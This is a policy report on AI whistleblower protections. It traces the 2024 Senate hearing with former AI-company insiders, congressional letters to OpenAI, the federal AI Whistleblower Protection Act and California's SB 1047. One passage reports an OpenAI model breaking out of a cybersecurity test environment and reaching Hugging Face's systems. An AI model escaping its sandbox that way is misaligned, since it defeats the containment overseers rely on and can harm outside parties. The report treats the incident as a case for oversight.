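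Saunders's three-year forecast runs until 2027, so it is still open in December 2026. A system that could cause a catastrophe would fulfill it even if no catastrophe happened, and people may disagree about whether a given system qualifies. If none does by the deadline, that alone won't prove Saunders wrong, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

### Voluntary rules and shrinking safety teams

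Harris's main claim was that voluntary self-regulation doesn't work, and he supported it with a story from Facebook. In 2018 the company decided to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. Harris wrote that TikTok then attracted users with such videos, and that Facebook and Instagram have been trying to win users back ever since with short videos of the kind they had cut. The story illustrates his view that a company that restrains itself loses customers to one that doesn't, though it doesn't prove much about cause and effect, because TikTok might well have grown anyway.

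Blumenthal first asked about another of Harris's claims, that trust and safety teams, which deal with harms such as fraud, harassment and election interference, had shrunk dramatically across the industry. He wanted to know whether this was true of every company. Harris pointed to a report by Free Press, an advocacy group, and to reports that Musk had let go of 81% of Twitter's staff after buying it. He said the one exception was TikTok, which had been hiring many of the people the other companies let go, and warned the senators that they wouldn't like this answer.

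He also told them a joke he had heard from inside the tech industry, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear will eat the slowest, so a company only needs to be a little faster than its worst competitor.

Blumenthal concluded that the size of these teams measures how committed a company is to safety. The measure is rough because a company can break up a safety team and spread its members among product teams, as Meta said it had done with some of Harris's former colleagues, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they still do safety work. Counting people is still better than relying on a press release, and Congress could require companies to report the numbers.

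The senators also took up Harris's written warning that companies ask for regulation in general but then oppose each particular bill, and that their lobbyists arrive at the last minute to change every "shall" to "may". Blumenthal repeated the first part in his opening statement, before Harris spoke. He later asked how the tech companies had behaved over Harris's California bills. Harris said that their public support differed from their private lobbying, and that the groups behind a bill often had to weaken it several times. He didn't name any company or clause, so the senators couldn't check the charge.

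He added that California could not do everything itself, because licensing and registration would be expensive to enforce, the state was short of money, and the tech industry was a large part of its economy. He thought only Congress could pass the kind of law that Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind.

### Data analysis and foresight

Mitchell talked most about how engineers build AI and least about any one company's conduct. In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) described an incident from 2015, when she was at Microsoft. She gave an AI system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot that had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great the explosion was, because she had trained it on data full of cheerful remarks.

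Mitchell concluded from this that developers generally collect enormous amounts of data without examining it closely, and that there is no mature science of how what goes into a model affects what comes out. When Padilla asked her to explain, she said that a cook knows what an extra egg will do to a cake, but AI developers have no such recipes. She wanted the government to pay for research on the question and to require companies to document their data, with confidential details going only to vetted outsiders.

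Her other theme was foresight. She had designed a grid for developers to fill in before they build anything. One side lists the people who will use a system or be affected by it, and the other lists the situations they might use it in. Both sides include the ones developers don't intend. The difficulty, she wrote, is that companies generally don't reward foresight.

She thought that regulation should set goals and leave the methods to engineers. A law meant to protect fairness might, for example, forbid AI systems to infer a person's gender, but a developer may need that information to show that a system treats men and women equally.

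Blumenthal cited her testimony when he turned to child sexual abuse images. He told her she had written that training AI on such material makes the model likely to generate more of it. She had actually written that a model trained on images of children will probably be able to generate images of children, and that the same goes for other kinds of harmful content. His version follows easily enough from hers, and she didn't object. She did point out that looking for illegal images in a dataset may itself break the law, so researchers need the government's help to do it.

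### What each of the seven senators asked

The other five senators each had one turn, and none mentioned how a witness had left a company or what the witness had lost by leaving.

Durbin asked whether the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. He contrasted AI, which private companies are building, with the Manhattan Project, which the government ran itself. Mitchell said that agencies could hire the experts they needed, but that large tech companies were offering people million-dollar pay packages. Harris recalled the botched launch of healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, and asked for more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI models.

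Kennedy questioned the proposals more closely than anyone else. He had Harris explain labels on AI-generated content one kind at a time, then asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared it to a law or medical licence, which people can lose if they break the profession's code. Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, and Harris said that systems should be unable to harm people, discriminate or give dangerous advice. A regulator would still have to turn these aims into rules. Kennedy also asked why existing law on contracts and injuries wasn't enough. Toner said that it was very unclear who in the chain from developer to user should be responsible for unintended harm, and that the nearest precedent, liability for insecure software, hadn't worked especially well.

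Klobuchar quoted Mitchell's recommendation that companies study the foreseeable effects of a technology before they release it, and applied it to news publishers, whose articles AI companies use as training data. She then turned to her two bills on AI in elections, which she said Senator Mitch McConnell was holding up. Padilla asked the witnesses what they thought of a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell both welcomed it, although neither knew the details.

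Blackburn argued for a federal privacy law and asked Toner about Meta's plan to train AI on the public posts of British users. Toner thought Meta was already doing this with Americans' posts and had held off in Britain because of the privacy law there, which would make it an example of regulation working. Blackburn also asked about AI agents, which take actions on their own as well as answer questions, and Toner said the leading companies were all working on them.

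Of the witnesses, Saunders had most clearly chosen to give something up, and only Blumenthal asked him any questions. Blackburn addressed him by name, but then turned to her privacy bill and asked Toner her question.

| Senator | Main questions | Departure or cost mentioned? | Claim pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Safety teams, OpenAI's guardrails, whistleblowing, staff incentives, elections, abuse images, open models, innovation | Yes: praised the witnesses' courage and said that all four had left over safety; named no loss | Companies' own safeguards give way under commercial pressure |
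| Hawley (R) | Whether Altman's assurances were accurate; competition with China | Yes: gave a reason for Toner's exit from the board; named no loss | Safety processes at OpenAI; China as an excuse for not regulating |
| Durbin (D) | Whether the government has the expertise to regulate AI | No | The need for technical staff in government |
| Kennedy (R) | Labels on AI content, licensing, existing liability law | No | Harris's case for labels and licences; Toner's for clearer liability |
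| Klobuchar (D) | Payment for journalism; election deepfakes; her own bills | No | Mitchell on foreseeable harm; Harris on elections |
| Padilla (D) | The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements; how training data affects a model | No | Independent testing; Mitchell on data analysis |
| Blackburn (R) | Meta's use of public posts; AI agents; her own bills | No | None directly; she made the case for a privacy law |

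## From the whistleblower exchange to bills in Congress

No senator brought up anything the witnesses had lost, but Saunders raised OpenAI's exit agreement himself. After Blackburn's turn, Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned protecting whistleblowers and invited any of them to say more. Saunders answered first. He was the only person at the hearing to argue for a whistleblower law by citing what a company could take from its critics.

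### The exchange

Saunders described OpenAI's exit agreement to the senators, including the threat to employees' equity and the duty to keep the agreement secret. He said the agreement had made him aware of the legal situation employees face if they want to talk about problems.

He said little about his own case. According to Hendrix's transcript, he didn't mention that he had signed the agreement, what his equity was worth, or that OpenAI had since dropped the terms. He went straight on to two remedies. He said employees need to know whom in government to approach, and that this should be someone who understands the issue and can act on it. They also need legal protection that covers suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes.

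The exit agreement alone doesn't justify both remedies, because Congress could respond by banning only contracts that stop people from reporting crimes. But an employee worried about something dangerous and legal would still have to choose between keeping her shares and giving a warning, so Saunders needed the wider protection too.

Mitchell agreed with him and described the problem from the employee's side. She had had to work out for herself when reporting a problem counts as whistleblowing and when it breaches a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). She wanted an agency that people could call with hypothetical questions, and she suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff. As things stood, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers, and you might lose your job and then be unable to afford a lawyer. She put all of this hypothetically and didn't mention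 that Google had dismissed her.

Toner then explained that because there are few rules for AI, many of the practices that worry insiders are legal, and it is very unclear whether existing whistleblower laws apply to someone who reports them. An employee would have to guess, for example, whether her concern was financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to protect her. Toner concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

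Harris didn't answer this question. Blumenthal told Toner that her point was really important and restated it. He said a company that fails to develop safety features for a product may not be breaking any law, so a strict reading of whistleblower law may not cover a report about that failure, even if the practice is unethical and harmful. He then moved on to whether companies' promotions and bonuses reward safety.

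Blumenthal's version kept the gap in the law but left out the exit agreement, the threatened equity, the company lawyers and the government contact point. It relied on what Toner and Saunders said about the law rather than on what had happened to Saunders. That was a reasonable choice for a former state attorney general, since OpenAI had withdrawn its terms by then and the legal gap remained. But a law that protects more kinds of report does little for people who have signed away the right to make them, unless it also addresses those contracts.

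Within a week, Whistleblower Network News published the exchange, "edited for clarity", in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry Discussed* (2024). The article began Saunders's answer after his description of the exit agreement and cut Mitchell's remark about being unable to pay for a lawyer. The editors were probably just saving space, but readers of a specialist publication on whistleblowing got the recommendations without the personal experience behind them.

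### Three letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress already knew about the exit agreements. Between 22 July and 8 August 2024, they sent Altman three letters that addressed the agreements, all in response to press reports and complaints by OpenAI employees.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wrote the first letter with senators Luján, Welch, Warner and King. It contains twelve numbered requests, most of them about safety and security (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, how it would prevent the theft of its models, and whether it would let the government test its next major model before release.

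Four of the twelve questions were about employees' freedom to raise problems. The senators wanted OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as the power to bar them from share sales, which shows they had noticed that a promise not to cancel equity was not enough. They pointed out that OpenAI required its own suppliers to have whistleblower channels and a policy against retaliation, and asked whether it followed these rules itself.

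Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, mostly on behalf of government employees. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) told Altman that he had obtained a letter anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had written to the SEC chairman. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal law in several ways, including by requiring employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report to the SEC.

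Grassley also cited the Right to Warn letter and a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. None of these three questions was about testing, and he didn't mention equity. He was concerned that regulators and Congress might not hear what employees knew, which would be equally harmful however much money the employee stood to lose.

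Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a letter on 8 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). It is the only one of the three letters to argue from what employees stood to lose. It said that OpenAI's terms had forced people to choose between "their financial future and their ability to speak out on safety concerns". Warren and Trahan used the financial cost to employees as evidence, as Saunders did when he described the agreement in September.

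They cited Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India, which they dated to 2022, and added that Microsoft had at first denied it. They quoted an unnamed former employee who described safety work done to meet shipping dates as "rushed and not very solid." Saunders later made much the same complaint to the subcommittee. They also quoted a former director, through a CNBC report, on why the board couldn't believe what Altman told it. The director was probably Toner, who had given her reasons on a podcast that May.

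Warren and Trahan asked the most searching questions. OpenAI had told Schatz's group on 31 July that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for employees in March and had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff. In May, it had announced voiding them for only a "majority" of former staff. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who made one. They asked whether the employee handbook, which now promised freedom to report, would override the employment contract if the two conflicted. They also wanted a flowchart showing who could veto a product's release on safety grounds and who could overrule the veto. Nearly six weeks later, Toner told Hawley that who makes such decisions was one of the important questions.

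Three groups of legislators had already taken up the silencing of OpenAI's staff before the four witnesses appeared as a panel. One of the witnesses, Saunders, had contributed earlier as one of the thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter. Two of the legislators who had written letters about the issue, Grassley and Schatz, later sponsored a bill.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, when he chaired the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five original co-sponsors: Schatz, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Including Grassley, the sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

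Klobuchar, Blackburn and Hawley had all questioned the four witnesses, but none of them had asked about whistleblowing. Blumenthal, who had asked about it, is not on the list. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, shows only one later addition, Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan. Blumenthal could still support the idea without co-sponsoring the bill, but his absence weakens the case that the exchange led directly to it.

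The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, whatever its size. It doesn't apply only to companies that build advanced AI. A nurse who reports that her hospital is using a dangerous diagnostic system could come under it as well as a researcher at OpenAI. It protects reports of three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
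- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

The employee's belief has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. This is a slightly stricter test than the good faith Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, because an employee can be sincere and still unreasonable.

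The second item fills the gap that Toner and Saunders described. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates this gap with an invented company whose tests show that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model anyway and publicly misrepresents the test results. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who reports it to the government today may have no remedy if the company fires her.

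The words "substantial and specific" come from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have some experience with them. They also limit which reports the bill would protect. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. Saunders's estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophic system within three years might well fail the test, but the specific weakness he described in OpenAI's security fits the third item almost exactly. The sponsors didn't say they had taken that item from him, and they may not have, since Schatz had asked OpenAI about the theft of its models two months before the hearing.

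An employee can make a protected report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her own supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Testimony in a congressional investigation is also protected, but reports to journalists and campaign groups are not. Bullock and Arnold defend such limits because companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and a law without limits might let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor.

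If a company retaliates, the employee first complains to the Secretary of Labor. The bill's procedure comes from aviation law, under which the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If the Secretary hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

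Those remedies suit someone like Mitchell, whose employer dismissed her, better than someone like Saunders, who resigned and so would have no use for reinstatement or back pay. If OpenAI had cancelled his equity because he made a protected report, he would have had to recover its value as compensation or under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy". The bill also offers no rewards, whereas, according to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

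The bill's last clause deals with exit agreements. No contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive the rights the bill creates, and no agreement can force an employee into private arbitration before she seeks a remedy. If this had been law when Saunders resigned in February 2024, OpenAI could still have asked him to promise not to criticise the company, and the bill would not have helped him if he broke that promise in a magazine interview. But the promise could not have stopped him from reporting a substantial danger to a senator. Cancelling his equity for doing so, or threatening to, would have counted as retaliation, because the bill also covers the terms of "post-employment".

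The bill's weakness is that it has no penalty for putting an unenforceable promise in a contract. Someone who reads the contract without knowing the statute may keep quiet, and so may someone who knows the statute but can't face a lawsuit. Bullock and Arnold write that the threat of a suit can already deter people under existing law, even if the suit might not succeed.

The bill includes more of what the witnesses asked for in the exchange than Blumenthal's restatement did, but it leaves out the practical help.

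| Raised by the witnesses | Did Blumenthal restate it? | Is it in the 2025 bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reports of dangers that break no law (Saunders, Toner) | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Contracts that set employees' equity against their freedom to speak (Saunders) | No | Partly: a contract can't waive the right to make a protected report |
| A government contact point that understands AI (Saunders) | No | No |
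| Advice on when and how to report, including for new staff (Mitchell) | No | No |
| The expense of fighting a company's lawyers (Mitchell) | No | Partly: the employer pays if the employee wins |

### The reasons the sponsors gave

*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, justifies the bill by the "chilling effect" of AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs on people who want to inform the government. The only background it gives is Grassley's letter to Altman. None of the sponsors mentioned the four witnesses or the hearing in the statements they issued with the bill.

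This argument rests on how companies treat their staff, so it belongs with cost as evidence, but it is about a class of people and involves no particular loss. Grassley also put it in the present tense, more than nine months after OpenAI had told senators that it had voided its non-disparagement terms. A few weeks later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* referred to the companies' "alleged use" of such agreements, which is fairer to them. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's change of policy left it and every other company legally free to write new terms, so the case for a law doesn't depend on whether any of them still uses such terms.

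The other sponsors gave different reasons. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators and the public do. Schatz only described what the bill would protect. Obernolte called protecting people who report security weaknesses a matter of national security. Coons's reason is closest to what senators had valued in the witnesses at the hearing, which was their access to the companies. That reason would apply equally to an employee who had given up nothing.

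One supporter, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, did mention sacrifice. He said in Grassley's release that the bill would honour "brave individuals" and let them do the right thing "without giving up their careers". *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Coons, 2025) quotes only the sentence before that, about the government's need for accurate information.

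Twenty-two organisations wrote in June 2025 to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. They argued that insiders had often been the first to warn about technologies, and that the conduct they warned about was frequently dangerous but not yet illegal. For AI, they relied on the Right to Warn letter but did not name Saunders or any other signatory.

Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* traces the bill to the same letter and to the SEC complaint. Bullock and Arnold begin a little earlier, with the May 2024 news about OpenAI's exit paperwork, and write that the controversy helped convince lawmakers that a new law was needed. They quote no lawmaker in support, but Grassley's letter and press release also suggest this. All of these accounts of the bill's origins stop in the summer of 2024, before the hearing.

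An innocent explanation is that Saunders's description of the exit agreement was no longer news by September, and a senator writing a short press release would naturally cite his own letter rather than another senator's hearing. The hearing may still have made Hawley, Klobuchar or Blackburn more willing to sign on, but none of them left a statement saying so.

The bill also appeals to people who disagree with much of what the witnesses wanted. It doesn't require companies to test a model, publish anything or delay a release. Bullock and Arnold note that Obernolte had led the push for a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and that some commentators with libertarian views had welcomed similar whistleblower protections. A legislator who thinks Saunders's forecast is absurd can vote for the bill and expect it to cost the industry almost nothing. Its bipartisan support is therefore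 weak evidence that Congress accepted the witnesses' views on how dangerous AI is.

### The defence bill and other proposals in 2026

The Senate referred the bill to Cassidy's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. More than a year later, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated on 5 June 2026, still listed that referral as the latest action.

That month, Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They praised it for protecting contractors as well as employees, though the 2025 bill already did that. There is no sign that Congress has adopted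 the amendment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that business was still lobbying both armed services committees on the wider defence bill in October.

Sayidali and colleagues emphasize personal cost more than the sponsors had. They open with Daniel Kokotajlo, who put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. He suits their purpose better than Saunders would have, because he refused the contract while the threat was in force. They use his case mainly to show that the law offered him little protection, but their description of a man who "chose the warning and gambled the money" also gives readers a reason to trust him.

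In a newer case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As with Mitchell and Google, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under Grassley's bill, she would first have to show that she had reported a substantial and specific danger and that the report contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

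Their other argument relies on a hypothetical whistleblower rather than an actual victim. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test recently broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown weakness and reached the systems of Hugging Face. They imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Federal law protects government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, but private-sector protections mostly depend on particular kinds of wrongdoing, so it is unclear whether she would have been safe from retaliation. Toner made the same argument at the hearing in general terms, and they apply it to a real incident.

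The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward but think Grassley's bill is the strongest of the current proposals. They say all the proposals still fail to address some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet.

Such protections may matter more if Congress also overrides state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Obernolte and Trahan had written a draft that would do this for three years. Obernolte was a sponsor of the House whistleblower bill, and Trahan had co-written the 2024 letter on whistleblowers with Warren. Six months before the report, a coalition of whistleblower groups had warned in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state laws would leave employees with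 a right to report violations of "laws that no longer exist".

Grassley's bill would avoid part of that problem because it counts only violations of federal law. But few federal rules are specific to AI yet, so an employee with a safety concern would usually have to rely on the clause about substantial and specific danger, and a court would have to decide whether the danger she reported was specific enough.

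## How former employees shaped the whistleblower clauses of SB 1047

Grassley and his co-sponsors left little evidence of whom they had listened to. The link between former employees and the wording of a bill is better documented in California, where it dates from the summer before the Senate hearing.

Former employees seem to have influenced how much SB 1047's whistleblower protections covered, but the bill didn't start with them. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). That was eight days before Saunders resigned from OpenAI and more than three months before Vox disclosed the company's exit agreement. Wiener later told an Assembly committee that the bill had contained whistleblower protections "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*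 (2024).

### The clause in June 2024

SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models", which at first meant mainly AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test each model for the ability to cause "critical harm", and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines critical harm narrowly. The definition covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model that does something criminal with little human oversight. Other harms count only if they are comparably severe.

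The June version of the whistleblower clause protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's rules, if they had reasonable cause to believe it. The developer also had to inform everyone working on covered models of their rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint if that served the public interest.

The clause did not cover dangers that broke no rule, the ones the Right to Warn signatories had complained about two weeks earlier. The bill narrowed this gap by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an employee who found such a risk in a product already on sale would usually have found a violation too. The gap mattered more before release, while a company was still deciding what to do with a model, and for an engineer who could see a danger but couldn't tell which rule it broke.

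### The committee's use of the letter

Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee opened their analysis of 18 June with the Right to Warn letter. The three quoted paragraphs describe AI's benefits and its risks, including the possible loss of control of AI systems and human extinction. The excerpt ends with the claim that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

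None of these paragraphs mentions equity, exit agreements or retaliation, which the letter discusses further down. The quotation describes the signatories only as current and former employees of AI companies, so staff were relying on the signatories' access to those companies and on what they had to say, which this report counts as a use of content.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also used the letter to support the bill as a whole. Staff wrote that the signatories had drawn attention to companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks, and that SB 1047 would strengthen those obligations. The staff then described the risk assessments, audits and new state oversight body that the bill would create, but mentioned whistleblower protection only briefly.

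Near the end, staff listed six matters on which Wiener had agreed to keep working, including "expanding whistleblower protections" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Staff gave no reason for the expansion and didn't connect it to the letter they had quoted eighteen pages earlier. Supporters and opponents didn't mention whistleblowers in the arguments that staff reprinted.

The members did not discuss the subject either when they met that afternoon. Wiener mentioned the protections in passing and said he was refining them with the Judiciary Committee. Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting and whether the state could hire enough technical experts. Josh Hoover asked what balance the opponents would prefer, and Joe Patterson said he needed more time to study a large set of amendments. Nobody brought up the letter or anyone who had left an AI company. The committee passed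 the bill 8–0, with three members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

Wiener made an argument similar to the letter's point about incentives. He said that even if every company meant to test its models properly, no one knew who would run those companies in one year or five, or what profit pressure they would face. He could have taken this from the letter, but it is a common argument for regulating any industry.

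### What changed in the summer

The Judiciary Committee's staff published their analysis on 1 July. The committee approved the bill by nine votes to one the next day, and the amended text appeared on 3 July. California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate* quoted the staff as saying that AI's rapid advance presents "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges", and reported their concern that highly trained models can behave unpredictably.

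These reasons are about the technology and don't depend on what former employees had lost or said. They help explain why a member might vote for SB 1047, but an unpredictable model is at least as much a reason for testing as for protecting the people who work on it. The reasons therefore explain little about why the whistleblower clause grew.

The 3 July version of SB 1047 expanded the whistleblower clause considerably. According to its digest, the clause now applied to developers' contractors and subcontractors, and it protected reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could also take their reports to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workers' complaints of retaliation. The July text allowed both the Commissioner and the Attorney General to sue, but by late August only the Attorney General could.

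| | June 2024, as committee staff summarised it | The bill that passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Developers of covered models | Those developers and their contractors and subcontractors |
| What an employee could report | That the developer was breaking the bill's rules | That, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| To whom | The Attorney General | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner |
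| Which contracts it barred | Any that stopped a report to the Attorney General | Any that stopped a report to either official |
| Duties inside the company | Clear notice of employees' rights | Yearly written notice, and an anonymous way to report problems |

The right to report a danger was the most important addition, because existing law offered little protection. *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024), from a whistleblower law firm, describes the alternatives. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, protects employees of publicly traded companies, so it didn't cover OpenAI. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of unlawful activity. An employee who loses her job can also sue for wrongful discharge, but she often needs to point to a law that her employer broke.

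Contractors matter because companies hire outsiders for some of their safety work. A specialist whose firm tests a model for a few weeks may learn as much about its dangers as a permanent employee, and the developer can simply decline to renew the firm's contract.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) explains that employees could use the anonymous channel to report broken laws, misleading statements about safety, or risks the company had failed to disclose to its employees. An employee who suffered retaliation for going to the state could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order against the employer. Such an order can protect an employee while the case is still going on, which matters if she has just lost her salary.

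Broad-Cavanagh considers these clauses "notable steps" towards what the Right to Warn signatories had asked for. That seems right, but the clauses fell well short of it. The signatories wanted anonymous reports to reach regulators and outside experts too, but the bill required only an internal process. A company could still have made a departing employee promise never to criticise it, as long as it didn't use the promise to block a report to the two state officials. The bill also did not protect an employee who went public after every other route had failed.

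The privacy committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to come under the bill. If they were right, the whistleblower clause would have protected no one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind until those companies trained a much larger model. The Legislature's digest also refers only to "an employee", so it is unclear how much the clause would have helped signatories who had already resigned.

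### Bauer-Kahan's reason

The best evidence of why the clause grew comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the privacy committee and sat on the Judiciary Committee. She told CalMatters in August that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements.

She cited the harm companies had done to their employees as evidence, but she didn't say that the insiders deserved more trust because of what they had risked.

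The wording about muzzling is the reporter's summary of what she said. In a written statement quoted in the article, she argued that employees must be able to report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation. She added that protection shouldn't be limited to the known risks of advanced AI, since these systems might cause harms nobody can yet predict. This second argument is about content and resembles the Right to Warn signatories' complaint about whistleblower law. She may have taken it from them, but she didn't name them.

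Her argument about muzzling supports having a bill override contracts, and her argument about unpredictable harms supports protecting reports of dangers that break no rule. Both arguments are somewhat broader than SB 1047. The bill would not have helped a former employee who felt muzzled because she couldn't talk to a newspaper. It would have protected reports about unknown dangers only if someone could already make a reasonable case that they might kill large numbers of people or do damage on a similar scale.

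The order of events supports her account. According to the article, the committee made its recommendation shortly after the letter, Vox's report on the exit agreements, and OpenAI's decision to disband a safety team. But any of the three could have prompted the recommendation, and Bauer-Kahan's remark about punitive agreements fits the Vox report at least as well as the letter.

California also had an earlier law limiting silencing contracts, the Silenced No More Act, which lets workers speak about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for technology whistleblowers, co-sponsored it. Legislators who knew that law could easily have thought of extending it to dangerous technology without help from OpenAI's former staff. Still, a committee chair cited what insiders had said about their contracts as a reason for her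 own amendment. No sponsor of the federal bill linked it as directly to the Senate hearing.

### Kokotajlo and the India launch

Of these former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice. If he thought OpenAI was 90% likely to cancel his nearly $2 million of equity when he refused to sign, being free to speak must have been worth about $1.8 million to him. OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's equity, so he risked the money rather than giving it up.

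Kokotajlo had a much better credential than Saunders, yet staff didn't mention him in the June analysis. No one mentioned him when the committee debated the bill either, and Bauer-Kahan spoke of insiders in general.

In the same CalMatters article, Kokotajlo said he had witnessed the breach of safety rules in India in 2022. He believed SB 1047 would have either prevented it or led an employee to report it promptly.

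This is probably wrong if read literally. Committee staff believed GPT-4 was too small to be a covered model, so OpenAI would have had no duties under the bill in 2022. An employee might have tried to argue that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that a model like GPT-4 could cause such harm.

He was probably thinking of what the same conduct would mean with a larger model. If so, his argument is reasonable. A developer of a covered model would have had to put its safety procedures in writing and follow them, so skipping an approval step could have broken the law as well as a company rule. An employee could have reported it even under the narrower clause of June. But Toner told the senators that the breach was Microsoft's. If OpenAI had followed its own procedures and a partner had ignored them, the employee would have had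 to show that OpenAI was responsible for what its partner did.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that "sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong", and he wanted independent organisations with the necessary expertise to check whistleblowers' concerns. That is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks his own fears about AI are exaggerated. It also means that his sacrifice, however impressive, should count for little once someone has investigated what he reported.

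### The employees' letters and OpenAI's response

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied with *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), an open letter dated 22 August to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe, had resigned because they lost trust in it, and were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying.

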